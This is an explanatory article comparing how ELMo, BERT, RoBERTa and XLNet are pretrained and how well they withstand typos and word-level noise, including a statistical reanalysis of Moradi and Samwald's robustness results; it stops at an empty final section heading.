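# How BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo respond to noisy text, and what architecture and pretraining have to do with it

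## The four models and what each was trained to predict

ELMo, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa are encoders, neural networks that turn text into vectors. These are lists of numbers that a small added program can use to work out, say, whether a film review is favourable or which words in a news story name a person. ELMo came from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington in February 2018, BERT from Google that October, XLNet from Carnegie Mellon University and Google in June 2019, and RoBERTa from Facebook and the University of Washington a month later. All four lose accuracy when their input contains typos, missing words, grammatical errors or changed word order, and the losses vary with the model and the kind of damage. These differences may come from each model's best-known feature, such as ELMo's use of characters or XLNet's training on permuted orders, but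 judging that requires knowing how the models work and how much else differs between them.

An encoder learns in two stages. In pretraining, developers take a large body of unlabelled text, withhold some of the words, and adjust the network's parameters so that it gives those words a higher probability. The withheld words serve as the answers, so developers can train on billions of words without labelling them. In fine-tuning, they add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of one task. At both stages the network receives a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or smaller units. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is part of the model, because a network trained with one tokenizer will not work with another.

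### ELMo: characters and two LSTMs

ELMo has no fixed input vocabulary. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built each word's vector from its spelling. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), a later paper on the same family of models, lists the steps. Each character first gets a vector. Then 2,048 convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors, pass over the characters, each responding to a short run of them. A pooling step keeps only each filter's strongest response. Two "highway" layers, which let part of their input through unchanged, and a final projection reduce the result to 512 numbers. A word that never occurred in the training text, including a misspelled one, still gets a vector made from its characters.

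At this point the vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence. Context enters through LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one token at a time and carry a running state from each token to the next. ELMo has a two-layer LSTM that runs left to right and predicts each next word, and another that runs right to left and predicts each previous word. For a text of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, training maximises

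$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}) + \log p(t_k \mid t_{k+1},\dots,t_N)\Big).$$

The first term scores the prediction of a word from everything to its left, and the second scores the prediction from everything to its right. No term scores a prediction from both sides together. The two directions share the character encoder and the output layer but have separate LSTM parameters, and ELMo concatenates their vectors only afterwards.

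Most users do not fine-tune ELMo in the way they fine-tune the other three. Peters and colleagues froze its weights and passed its vectors to a separate network for the task. That network receives, for the word at position $k$, a weighted sum of ELMo's three layers (the character layer and the two LSTM layers):

$$\mathbf{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j\,\mathbf{h}_{k,j}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{k,j}$ is the vector from layer $j$, the weights $s_j$ add up to one, and $\gamma$ scales the weighted sum. The task network learns both $s_j$ and $\gamma$. In most cases, Peters and colleagues trained the LSTMs for one more pass over the task's text, without its labels, before freezing them.

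ELMo is an LSTM model, though people often list it as a transformer, probably because it appears alongside transformers in tables of results. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* compared ELMo-style vectors from three architectures, but the ELMo that people download and test is the LSTM version.

### BERT and RoBERTa: recovering hidden words

The other three models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, every position takes a weighted mixture of the vectors at all the positions it can attend to, with weights that the network computes from those vectors. Transformers use this operation, called self-attention, instead of carrying a running state along the text. BERT-large has 24 such layers. Because the mixing does not depend on word order, BERT adds to each token's vector a learned vector that encodes its position.

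In BERT, left and right context mix in every layer, which rules out ELMo's training task. If the network had to predict each word while all the other positions could draw on that word, the answer would leak back through the neighbours after a layer or two. The solution in Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, was to remove the answer from the input. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, altered the text at those positions, and trained the network to recover the originals. This is masked language modelling. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, write its objective as a sum of log-probabilities. In slightly simpler symbols, it is

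$$\max_\theta \ \sum_{i\in M} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid \tilde{w}),$$

where $M$ is the set of chosen positions, $w_i$ the original token at position $i$, $\tilde{w}$ the whole altered text, and $\theta$ the network's parameters. Only the chosen positions count towards the loss.

BERT's pretraining "alters" each chosen token in one of three ways. In Devlin and colleagues' example, the sentence is "my dog is hairy" and the chosen token is "hairy". A special mask symbol replaces it in 80% of cases, and a random word replaces it in 10%, giving for instance "my dog is apple". In the remaining 10%, "hairy" stays in place, but the network must still predict it. BERT uses this mixture because the mask symbol never occurs in real text, so a network that had learned to produce informative vectors only at mask symbols would be poorly prepared for fine-tuning. With the mixture, any visible word might be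 wrong and might be one the network has to predict, so the network needs an informative vector at every position.

The 80/10/10 rule masks 12% of all tokens, replaces 1.5% at random and leaves 1.5% chosen but unchanged. BERT therefore sees a wrong token about once in every 67 during pretraining, though these are whole-token replacements, not misspellings. The exact proportions matter little for clean text. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the smaller BERT scored 84.2% with the 80/10/10 rule, 84.3% when every chosen token was masked, and 83.6% when every one was replaced with a random word.

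BERT has a second training task, next-sentence prediction. Each training input consists of two passages, and the model predicts whether the second followed the first in the source. In half of the inputs it did, and in the other half the second passage comes from somewhere else. The loss from this task is added to the masked-word loss. The finished model predicts correctly 97% to 98% of the time.

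Devlin and colleagues tested how much two-sided context helps by comparing the smaller BERT with a left-to-right version trained on the same text, both without next-sentence prediction. On SQuAD, a test in which the model marks the answer to a question in a passage, the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) fell from 87.9 to 77.8 with the left-to-right version. MNLI accuracy fell less, from 83.9% to 82.1%. Adding a two-directional LSTM on top of the left-to-right model during fine-tuning raised its SQuAD score to 84.9. That LSTM had no pretraining, so the experiment is not a test of ELMo, but it suggests that combining the directions late recovers only part of what BERT gains by combining them throughout.

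Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, set out to replicate BERT and concluded that it was "significantly undertrained". They kept its architecture and masked-word objective but changed most of the rest of the training setup. RoBERTa chooses new positions to hide each time a text comes up (dynamic masking), whereas the original BERT code prepared a fixed set of masked copies in advance. It has no next-sentence task. It trains on sequences of up to 512 tokens throughout, whereas BERT spent the first 90% of its steps on sequences of 128. Its tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,000 units built from bytes, compared with BERT's 30,000 built from characters, and can encode any input without an "unknown" token. The larger vocabulary makes RoBERTa slightly bigger than BERT, by roughly 20 million parameters.

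RoBERTa differs from BERT most in the amount of training. BERT trained for a million steps with 256 sequences in each, or 256 million sequences in all. RoBERTa trained for half as many steps but with about 8,000 sequences in each, so it processed around sixteen times as many sequences. These came from 160GB of text, compared with 16GB for BERT.

### XLNet: predicting in a random order

Yang and colleagues wanted two-sided context without mask symbols. Their starting point was the older, autoregressive kind of language model, which splits the probability of a text into a product of factors, each the probability of one word given the words before it. ELMo's forward half is a model of this kind. But the product rule holds for any order of the words, and a text of $T$ tokens has $T!$ orders. XLNet's training draws one of them at random for each text and predicts the tokens in that order:

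$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(w_{\pi(i)}\mid w_{\pi(1)},\dots,w_{\pi(i-1)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the order drawn, $\pi(i)$ is the $i$-th position in that order, and $w_{\pi(1)},\dots,w_{\pi(i-1)}$ are the tokens at the positions that came earlier in it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the expectation, or average, over all orders. The network uses the same parameters for every order, so it learns to predict a token from any combination of tokens on its left and right.

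XLNet is autoregressive, but it follows the drawn order, and a word that comes earlier in that order can stand anywhere in the sentence. In fine-tuning there is no drawn order, and every position can attend to every other. A second common error is to conclude that XLNet has access only to the words on the left, because "autoregressive" usually means left to right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021), the study that tests all four models on noisy text, describes XLNet as using "decoder transformers", a label that readers also tend to associate with one-sided context.

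XLNet keeps the tokens of each training sentence in their original order rather than shuffling them, and the network receives their correct positions. The sampled prediction order only determines which tokens the attention mechanism may use for each prediction. Yang and colleagues call keeping the original order necessary because fine-tuning uses only naturally ordered text.

XLNet's objective does not work with a plain transformer, so the model uses what Yang and colleagues call two-stream attention. Suppose the network has already processed "is a city" at the end of a five-word sentence and must now predict one of the two missing words. Without the target's position, it would have to give the same probabilities for both. The prediction must therefore use the target's position but not its content, yet that content has to be available once the word becomes context for later predictions. To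 allow this, XLNet computes two vectors at each position. The query vector contains the position and the context, and is used to make the prediction. The content vector also contains the word itself, and serves as context for other predictions. The two streams share parameters, and fine-tuning drops the query stream, which leaves something close to an ordinary transformer.

XLNet is closer to BERT in two ways than the formula suggests. Predicting the first tokens of an order, with almost no context, made learning slow, so XLNet-large predicts only about the last sixth of each order, close to BERT's 15%. It also selects those targets in runs of one to five neighbouring tokens. XLNet differs more from BERT in using two components from Transformer-XL, an earlier language model. One encodes the distance between two tokens instead of the absolute position of each. The other stores the vectors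 from the previous stretch of text for use in processing the next. Like RoBERTa, XLNet-large also has no next-sentence task.

### One sentence under each objective

Yang and colleagues use the sentence "New York is a city" to compare BERT's objective with that of their own model, XLNet. The same comparison works for ELMo. The table shows the words available to each model when it predicts "York", treating each word as one token for simplicity.

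| Model and situation | Words available for predicting "York" |
|---|---|
| ELMo, left-to-right LSTM | New |
| ELMo, right-to-left LSTM | is, a, city |
| BERT or RoBERTa, only "York" hidden | New, is, a, city |
| BERT or RoBERTa, "New" and "York" both hidden | is, a, city |
| XLNet, order: is, a, city, New, York | New, is, a, city |
| XLNet, order: is, a, city, York, New | is, a, city |

Let $C$ stand for the three visible words, "is a city". When BERT has both of the other words hidden, its objective is the sum

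$$\log p(\text{New}\mid C) + \log p(\text{York}\mid C),$$

while XLNet, with the first of the two orders above, has

$$\log p(\text{New}\mid C) + \log p(\text{York}\mid C, \text{New}).$$

BERT predicts the two hidden words independently. Given only "is a city", the first gap might hold "New" or "Los" and the second "York" or "Angeles". BERT's two terms don't penalize "Los York", but XLNet's second term does. This advantage is smaller than the example suggests, because BERT learns the same connection when random masking hides only one of the two words. Yang and colleagues therefore claim only that XLNet learns more of the dependencies between words from the same targets.

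ELMo has a different limitation, in that each of its LSTMs predicts a word from the context on only one side. In "New York is a city", the left-to-right LSTM predicts "York" from "New", and the right-to-left LSTM predicts it from "is a city". BERT and XLNet can both learn to predict "York" from the two contexts together.

### What differs between the released models

Studies of noise mostly use the models as their developers released them. Moradi and Samwald used the original ELMo and the large versions of BERT (cased), RoBERTa and XLNet, which are the versions in the table below. ELMo's size and token count come from the release page of AllenNLP, the Allen Institute's language-processing project. The page also offers a second ELMo, labeled "5.5B", which is the same size but was trained on different text.

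| | ELMo (original) | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | XLNet-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Character convolutions, then two-layer LSTMs in each direction | Transformer, 24 layers, absolute positions | Same as BERT | Transformer, 24 layers, relative positions, memory of earlier text |
| Parameters | 93.6 million | 340 million | 355 million | Similar to BERT |
| Tokenizer | Whole words, spelled out in characters | WordPiece, 30,000 units | Byte-level, 50,000 units | SentencePiece |
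| Casing | Kept | Kept in the cased version | Kept | Kept |
| Objective | Next word and previous word, separately | Masked words and next-sentence prediction | Masked words, dynamic masking | Words in a random order |
| Text | About 800 million tokens of news | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia (16GB) | 160GB of books, Wikipedia, news, web pages and stories | 126GB of books, Wikipedia, news and web pages |
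| Training length | 10 passes over the text | 1 million steps of 256 sequences, about 40 passes | 500,000 steps of about 8,000 sequences | 500,000 steps of 2,048 or 8,192 sequences |
| Usual adaptation | Frozen; vectors feed a task network | Fine-tuning of all weights | Fine-tuning of all weights | Fine-tuning of all weights |

The XLNet paper gives the batch size as 2,048 in its main text and 8,192 in its list of settings. Liu and colleagues used the lower figure, which means XLNet was trained on four times as many sequences as BERT. The higher figure would put XLNet level with RoBERTa.

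The casing row shows no differences only because of the versions chosen here. An uncased BERT converts all text to lower case and strips the accents first, so stray capitals never reach the network. Uncased BERT is also more popular. Hugging Face's *BERT release* page shows 67.7 million downloads for the small uncased BERT and 253,000 for the large cased one. A robustness result for BERT-large cased may therefore not apply to the BERT that most people run.

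The last row may matter less than it appears to, at least on clean text. When Devlin and colleagues froze the smaller BERT and used its vectors as ELMo's users do, it scored 96.1 on finding names in news stories, against 96.4 with full fine-tuning. This result doesn't show whether the gap stays that small on noisy text. In Moradi and Samwald's comparison, the models also differ in their added layers. For most tasks, they passed ELMo's vectors through a dense layer of 128 units before the output layer.

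If one of these models handles some kind of noise better than another, a single score per model can't show why. BERT and RoBERTa are the easiest pair to compare because they share an architecture, which rules it out as the cause of a gap between them. The gap could still come from the tokenizer, the masking, the missing next-sentence task, the longer sequences, the training text or the amount of training. XLNet differs from BERT in nearly all of these and in architecture too. ELMo differs from the other three in every row of the table except casing. The effects of these differences may also offset each other, since a model could have a tokenizer that handles typos badly but training text that was full of them.

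Something similar has already happened with scores on clean text. Yang and colleagues trained an XLNet-large on BERT's books and Wikipedia alone, with BERT's batch size and number of steps. It beat BERT-large by 88.4% to 86.6% on MNLI and by 87.8 to 81.8 on SQuAD 2.0, a harder version of the question-answering test. This careful comparison suggested that the gain came from the permutation objective, perhaps with help from the Transformer-XL parts. A month later, Liu and colleagues trained BERT's own architecture on much the same text with their new recipe and got 89.0% and 87.3, so most of the improvement was available without giving up masked-word prediction. Their run does not isolate a cause either, since it changed the tokenizer and processed about three times as many sequences as BERT had. It still weakened the case for crediting the objective, and Liu and colleagues wrote that their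 results raised questions about how much architecture and objective matter next to "more mundane details like dataset size and training time".

Comparisons on noisy text are usually weaker than that one because they use models that are already trained and hold none of the training conditions fixed. To credit a difference in robustness to one row of the table, a researcher needs two models that differ only in that row. Without such a pair, it helps if the proposed cause predicts a pattern across kinds of noise. For example, a tokenizer that breaks up misspelled words should hurt a model on typos but make little difference when whole words are missing.

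## What robustness to noise means, tested on all four models

Testing such a prediction requires a defined set of errors and a way to score the damage they do. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, RoBERTa and ELMo classify about the same number of questions correctly when the text contains typos, but RoBERTa's score drops about 17 points from its level on clean text and ELMo's only about 9. ELMo is more robust if that means losing less accuracy, though the two are about equal if it means accuracy on noisy text. The comparison also depends on how much the scores would change with a different set of test questions.

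### Which changes count as noise

A perturbation is a defined change to an input text, such as swapping two neighbouring letters in one word. Character noise changes characters within words, and word noise drops, repeats, replaces or moves whole words. Researchers apply a perturbation to every text in a test set and run the same trained model on the original and altered texts.

The errors can fall at random, or an attacker can place them where they do the most harm. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a paper on image recognition, separates the two as average-case and worst-case performance. In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ a text with correct answer $y$, and $\Delta$ the set of permitted changes. The two quantities are

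$$\Pr_{\delta\sim\Delta}\big[f(\delta(x))=y\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(\delta(x))=y\big].$$

The left-hand measure is the probability that the model is still right after a randomly drawn change. The right-hand measure equals 1 only if the model is right after every permitted change. If a question allows fifty different typos and one of them leads to a wrong answer, the model scores 0.98 on the left-hand measure and 0 on the right-hand one.

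*Adv-BERT* (2020) found that typos in informative words harm BERT more than typos elsewhere, so an attacker can target those words. But *Noisy Text Data* (2020) found that typos in randomly chosen words already cause a substantial drop in its performance. Random noise is also fairer for comparing models. As Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) point out in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, attackers craft adversarial changes against a specific model, so two models under attack may not receive the same text.

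Random errors can still differ from those people make. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) distinguishes natural misspellings, which occur in real text, from synthetic ones, which a program generates. It adds a hybrid kind, in which a program inserts real misspellings into text that did not contain them. Nearly all the character noise in Moradi and Samwald's tests is synthetic. The exception is a set of common misspellings from Wikipedia, which fits the hybrid definition.

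Most noise tests assume that the correct answer stays the same. A question about the primary "lnaguage" in Iceland has the same answer as one that spells the word correctly. Other changes should alter the answer. Adding "not" to a film review may reverse its correct label, and a model that then keeps the old label is wrong because it ignored the change. A low score on negated text can therefore mean that a model is not sensitive enough, whereas a low score on typos means that it is too sensitive. Whether a change should alter the output also depends on the task. "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" has different answers from the same question without "not", but it still asks for a planet, so a model that only sorts questions by type should give the same output for both.

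### Noisy score, drop and retention

Let $S$ be a model's score on the original test set (the clean score) and $S_\delta$ its score on the perturbed copy (the noisy score). Two common measures of robustness combine them:

$$\text{drop}=S-S_\delta,\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{S_\delta}{S}.$$

The drop is measured in points, and retention is a fraction. The drop divided by the clean score is the relative drop, which equals one minus retention. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a comparison of encoders and larger generative models on noisy Bangla, reports the drop. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) includes the relative drop among its measures. When a test raises the noise in small steps, a curve fitted to retention also gives a decay rate, which is useful for comparing models before and after further training.

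A model's score on noisy text is enough to decide whether to use it on such text, but the score alone reveals little about the model's sensitivity to noise. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary translation systems. With noise, one falls from 40 to 38 on a scale of translation quality, while the other stays at 37. The first is the better choice for noisy text, even though it is more sensitive to noise. Niu and colleagues therefore define robustness as retention, meaning how much of its original quality a system keeps when the text is noisy.

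Retention can also mislead, because a model that guesses at random does equally badly on clean and noisy text, which gives it a retention of 1 and a drop of zero. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) warns about this problem with the ratio and compares two networks only after checking that their clean accuracies are similar. The warning applies here because ELMo's clean scores are well below those of the other three models on several tasks.

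None of these measures counts how many answers change. If noise breaks ten correct answers and fixes three wrong ones, the drop reflects only the net loss of seven. Niu and colleagues measure changes separately by comparing a system's output on noisy text with its output on clean text. In their translation experiments, this "consistency" correlated with retention at 0.91 or higher within each language pair, so retention was a reasonable guide to consistency there.

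### How Moradi and Samwald tested the models

Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned all four models on five tasks: sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC), judging whether film reviews are favourable (SST), finding names in news stories (CoNLL-2003), rating how similar two sentences are (the STS benchmark), and picking sentences that answer a question (WikiQA). They added noise only at test time, so the results show how the models handle noisy text without having been fine-tuned on it.

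There were fourteen perturbations, seven of each kind. The examples in the table come from TREC questions.

| Character noise | Example | Word noise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | first → firsdt | Delete a word | How much a ticket for the Titanic? |
| Delete a letter | discovered → discovred | Repeat a word | another name name for |
| Replace with a neighbouring key | Minister → Monister | Replace with a synonym | precious stone → valued rock |
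| Swap two letters | language → lnaguage | Add or remove a negation | is known → is not known |
| Repeat a letter | hearts → heartts | Confuse singular and plural verbs | What do a barometer measure? |
| Use a common misspelling | fluorescent → florescent | Change the verb tense | are → were |
| Change letter case | octopus → OCTOPUS | Reorder neighbouring words | the common most color eye |

Unlike the other changes in the character group, changing letter case doesn't create a spelling mistake. The letter-case results for BERT hold only for the cased version.

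Each text received changes of only one kind, up to a limit that ranged from one to four. For most perturbations, Moradi and Samwald altered the whole test set automatically and kept the original labels. Word deletion, negation and synonyms can change what a text means, so three annotators read the texts altered in these ways. They corrected a label where the right answer had changed and threw out texts that no longer made sense, until they had 200 for each task and setting. This took about a minute per text. To get 200 usable TREC questions, they had to check 221 with one deletion per text and 435 with four.

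A user study with 20 participants tested whether the automatic route was safe. Each participant saw 30 texts with supposedly harmless changes (all the character noise, plus repeated words, wrong verb number and changed tense), next to the originals. On average, they judged 94% of these texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. Seeing the original makes a garbled word easier to recognise, so 94% may be too high for readers who see only the noisy text. Still, it is far above the models' scores under character noise, which suggests that unreadable input does not cause most of their errors.

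The same participants judged 20 texts with deletions, synonyms, negations or changed word order. They found only 39% still meaningful and consistent with the original label. Another 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. These results are much worse than the annotators' discard rates imply, since the annotators kept 84% of texts with one change and 67% of texts with three, over the three perturbations they checked. If the four kinds of change were equally common in the user study, with one to three changes per text, the annotators' standard would have put the meaningful share at around 56% even if every reordered text had been meaningless. The participants' share was 51%. They were probably stricter, so the 200 "clean" noisy samples may still include texts that other readers would reject.

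Word order is the larger problem. Moradi and Samwald put reordering in the risky group for the user study but did not filter the reordered texts they gave the models, so a wrong answer may be a reasonable response to a sentence that has lost its meaning. This matters for the claim that XLNet's permutation objective helps it with reordered words.

### RoBERTa and ELMo on misspelled questions

The measures diverge most clearly on TREC. The noisy scores below are averages over the seven kinds of character noise, with one change per question.

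| TREC, character noise | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 90.4 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 84.8 |
| Noisy score | 74.5 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Drop | 15.9 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Retention | 82.4% | 81.5% | 81.9% | 89.5% |

By noisy score, RoBERTa and ELMo tie. By drop, RoBERTa loses nearly twice as much. By retention, ELMo is again ahead, but the contrast looks milder, at roughly 90% against 82%. (Moradi and Samwald's published drops are a tenth of a point lower than these, apparently because they cut off the second decimal instead of rounding.)

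Drop and retention favour the same model here, but they can disagree. On WikiQA with one word-level change, XLNet has a much higher average noisy score than ELMo, 85.4 to 78.0. ELMo has the smaller drop, 7.5 points to XLNet's 8.0. But XLNet has the higher retention, 91.5% to 91.2%, because ELMo's loss comes out of a lower clean score. The gaps in drop and retention are tiny, and a reader who saw only one of the three measures could conclude that XLNet is far ahead, slightly ahead or slightly behind.

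ELMo's score drops 8.3 points less than RoBERTa's on TREC because RoBERTa scores 8.3 points higher on clean text and the two models score the same on noisy text. The smaller drop therefore doesn't by itself show that ELMo handles typos better. RoBERTa may mostly lose the harder questions that only it could answer, or it may lose many easy questions that ELMo still gets right. The averages fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require question-by-question results for the questions that both models get right on clean text.

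Across the five tasks, the noisy scores are much closer together than the clean ones.

| Task, test items and measure | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 500, micro-F1 | 90.4 → 74.5 | 93.1 → 75.9 | 92.0 → 75.3 | 84.8 → 75.9 |
| SST, 2,210, accuracy | 92.2 → 74.7 | 94.0 → 75.6 | 93.1 → 76.0 | 87.6 → 76.4 |
| CoNLL-2003, 3,453, F1 | 92.6 → 80.4 | 93.3 → 80.8 | 92.7 → 80.5 | 90.2 → 79.9 |
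| STS, 1,379, correlation × 100 | 82.5 → 72.6 | 83.9 → 73.4 | 83.3 → 72.8 | 80.7 → 71.5 |
| WikiQA, 630, F1 | 91.6 → 79.3 | 94.9 → 81.4 | 93.4 → 80.9 | 85.5 → 77.6 |

On SST, for example, the clean scores span 6.4 points and the noisy scores span 1.7. The model with the highest clean score, here RoBERTa, therefore tends to have the largest drop. With one character change per text, RoBERTa has the largest drop on four of the five tasks, and on the fifth XLNet's drop is 0.1 points larger. Across all five tasks and four settings for the number of changes, RoBERTa has the largest drop in 10 of 20 cases, XLNet in seven and BERT in three. ELMo has the smallest drop in all 20.

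Moradi and Samwald nevertheless write that RoBERTa "still performs better than the other models", and that ELMo gets the lowest scores in general. Their claim is about which model to use rather than how much each model's score drops, and it mostly holds for scores on noisy text. RoBERTa has the top score in 22 of the 35 combinations of task and character perturbation, although in none of the seven for sentiment. ELMo has the lowest score of the four models for every kind of character noise on CoNLL-2003 and STS.

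CoNLL-2003 comes closest to a fair comparison because BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet start within 0.7 points of each other on clean text. Character noise hurts the three about equally, with average drops of 12.2, 12.5 and 12.2 points. ELMo drops by 10.3 points, but its clean score is 2.4 points below BERT's, which could account for the smaller drop.

The average over seven perturbations also hides how much common misspellings lower scores. They cut RoBERTa's score from 93.1 to 60.5 on TREC and from 94.0 to 64.0 on SST. Sperduti and Moreo summarise the study by saying that RoBERTa loses 33% in text classification and 30% in sentiment analysis. Those figures match its losses in points under common misspellings, the worst of the seven perturbations. Its average losses on the two tasks are 17 and 18 points. ELMo also scores lowest on TREC with common misspellings, at 61.9, while its other six noisy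 scores there lie between 74.7 and 80.8.

Further changes to the same text lower the score surprisingly little. On TREC, RoBERTa's average drop is 17.1 points with one character change and 18.9 with four. The score after four changes is about 74, whereas it would be about 41 if each change removed the same share of the remaining correct answers. This may be partly because the number of changes is set as a maximum, and a short question rarely contains four words from a list of common misspellings. That explanation doesn't apply to inserted or swapped letters, which are possible in almost any word of three letters or more. The small additional drop would also make sense if the model failed on some questions after any typo and still answered others correctly after several, but the averages can't confirm this. In any case, the number of changes per text is a poor scale for measuring how fast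 a model deteriorates.

A related study, *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021), found the same main result for ELMo on medical text. It tested versions of BERT, XLNet and ELMo further trained on hospital notes. ClinicalELMo had the smallest average drop from character noise in all 16 combinations of task and number of changes. With one change per text, it also had the lowest score on noisy text in all four tasks, because its scores on clean text were the lowest. On the task of picking out names and other key phrases in clinical trial reports, its score fell from 69.4 to 64.3, while ClinicalXLNet's fell from 77.7 to 70.3.

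The group also hand-filtered reordered texts in that study. Word noise generally did more harm than character noise, the reverse of the result on general text. The user study was also less reassuring. Its ten medically trained participants judged, by majority vote, that 87% of the supposedly harmless samples kept their meaning, but only 30% of the risky ones did.

ELMo's small drops are thus repeatable, at least with this group's methods. One likely reason is that ELMo builds words from characters, but its low scores on clean text could also explain the small drops. RoBERTa's large drops are less certain, because a later paper also titled *Noisy Text Data* (2021) found that RoBERTa's scores fell less than those of BERT and XLNet on both sentence similarity and named-entity recognition as the error rate rose.

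### A mismatch in the sentiment data

Moradi and Samwald describe SST as having five classes, from very negative to very positive, but their clean scores on it, all between 87.6 and 94.0, are far too high for five classes. *Language Representation Models for Fine-Grained Sentiment Classification* (2020) reported a record of 60.2% on the five-class version with RoBERTa. SST also has a two-class version, with only positive and negative labels, and scores in the low nineties fit that version. *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) tested BERT on both.

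However, the test size of 2,210 that Moradi and Samwald list belongs to the five-class version. The usual two-class test set leaves out neutral reviews and has 1,821. They most likely took the description and sizes from the five-class version but ran the two-class one.

The mix-up matters little for comparing models within the task, since all four were presumably tested on the same reviews, but it does change how serious the drops look. With two classes of similar size, guessing gets about 50% right. RoBERTa's 64.0 on common misspellings is then only 14 points better than guessing, compared with 44 points on clean text, so it has lost about two-thirds of its advantage. Plain retention for the same result is 68%, which makes the loss look much smaller. On TREC, with 50 possible labels, guessing scores much lower, so a score near 60 still represents a good deal of skill. Moradi and Samwald's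 observation that noise lowers performance most on sentiment is based on drops in points, so it may even understate the damage.

### Which gaps exceed sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another 500 questions would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a test in which each answer is right or wrong. It measures the typical distance between the score on one sample and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a score $s$, written as a fraction, on $n$ independent questions, it is

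$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

The standard error formula applies directly to TREC, where micro-F1 equals accuracy because each question has one label. For a noisy score of 76% on 500 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.76\times 0.24/500}$, or about 1.9 points. For 75% on the 200 hand-checked samples, it is 3.1 points. The F1 scores on the other tasks and the correlations on STS need other formulas, so these figures are only a rough guide there.

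The gap between two models is less certain than either score. If each model had answered its own sample of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2},$$

and a gap would need to exceed 1.96 times this figure to pass the usual 95% test. But the models answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts $2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\mathrm{SE}_B\,r$ under the root, where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. Moradi and Samwald do not report that correlation. The last column of the table assumes 0.5, the value in one of Miller's worked examples.

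| Comparison on TREC | Gap in points | Margin, unpaired | Margin, paired with $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: RoBERTa over ELMo | 8.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Clean: RoBERTa over BERT | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Common misspellings: ELMo over BERT | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Deleted words (200 samples): RoBERTa over ELMo | 3.3 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Synonyms (200 samples): ELMo over BERT | 9.4 | 8.9 | 6.3 |

The third row shows the widest gap between any two models in any of the seven character-noise columns for TREC, and it is smaller than either margin. These data therefore don't justify ranking the four models by their scores on misspelled questions. RoBERTa's lead over ELMo on clean questions is far outside the margin. The gap between their drops in score is 8.3 points, which also exceeds its margin of 6.6 points. That margin treats all four scores behind the gap as independent, which probably overstates the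 error.

For the three perturbations tested on only 200 samples, a gap of three or four points between models is almost no evidence of a real difference. BERT's weakness on synonyms is better supported, because it trails RoBERTa by six to eight points on TREC, SST and WikiQA, and a gap that repeats across three datasets is stronger evidence than a gap on one. The drops for these perturbations also compare a clean score from the whole test set with a noisy score from 200 selected texts. If the selected texts were easier or harder than average, the drop would include that difference.

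With one character change, RoBERTa loses the most on four of the five tasks, but this is weak evidence that it is the most sensitive model. On those four tasks, it loses only 0.2 to 1.0 points more than the next model. If the three transformers were equally sensitive and the task results independent, one of them would still come last among the three on at least four tasks about one time in seven. The evidence that ELMo is the least sensitive is stronger, because it has the smallest drop on all five tasks. If all four models were equally sensitive, and the task results again independent, the chance that some model would do this is one in 256.

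Four models form six pairs, so fourteen perturbations and five tasks give 420 comparisons. About 21 of these would pass the 95% test by luck even if no model differed from another. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only after allowing for both pairing and the number of comparisons. The margins above include no such correction, and they may also be slightly too narrow for the smaller samples. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% intervals from the same formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions.

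Moradi and Samwald did run a significance test, but it compared training runs. They repeated the fine-tuning five times, found no statistically significant difference, and reported the first run. That is some evidence that the scores don't depend on a lucky run. All five runs used the same test questions, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the scores would change with new ones.

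## How a typo enters each model: characters, word pieces and bytes

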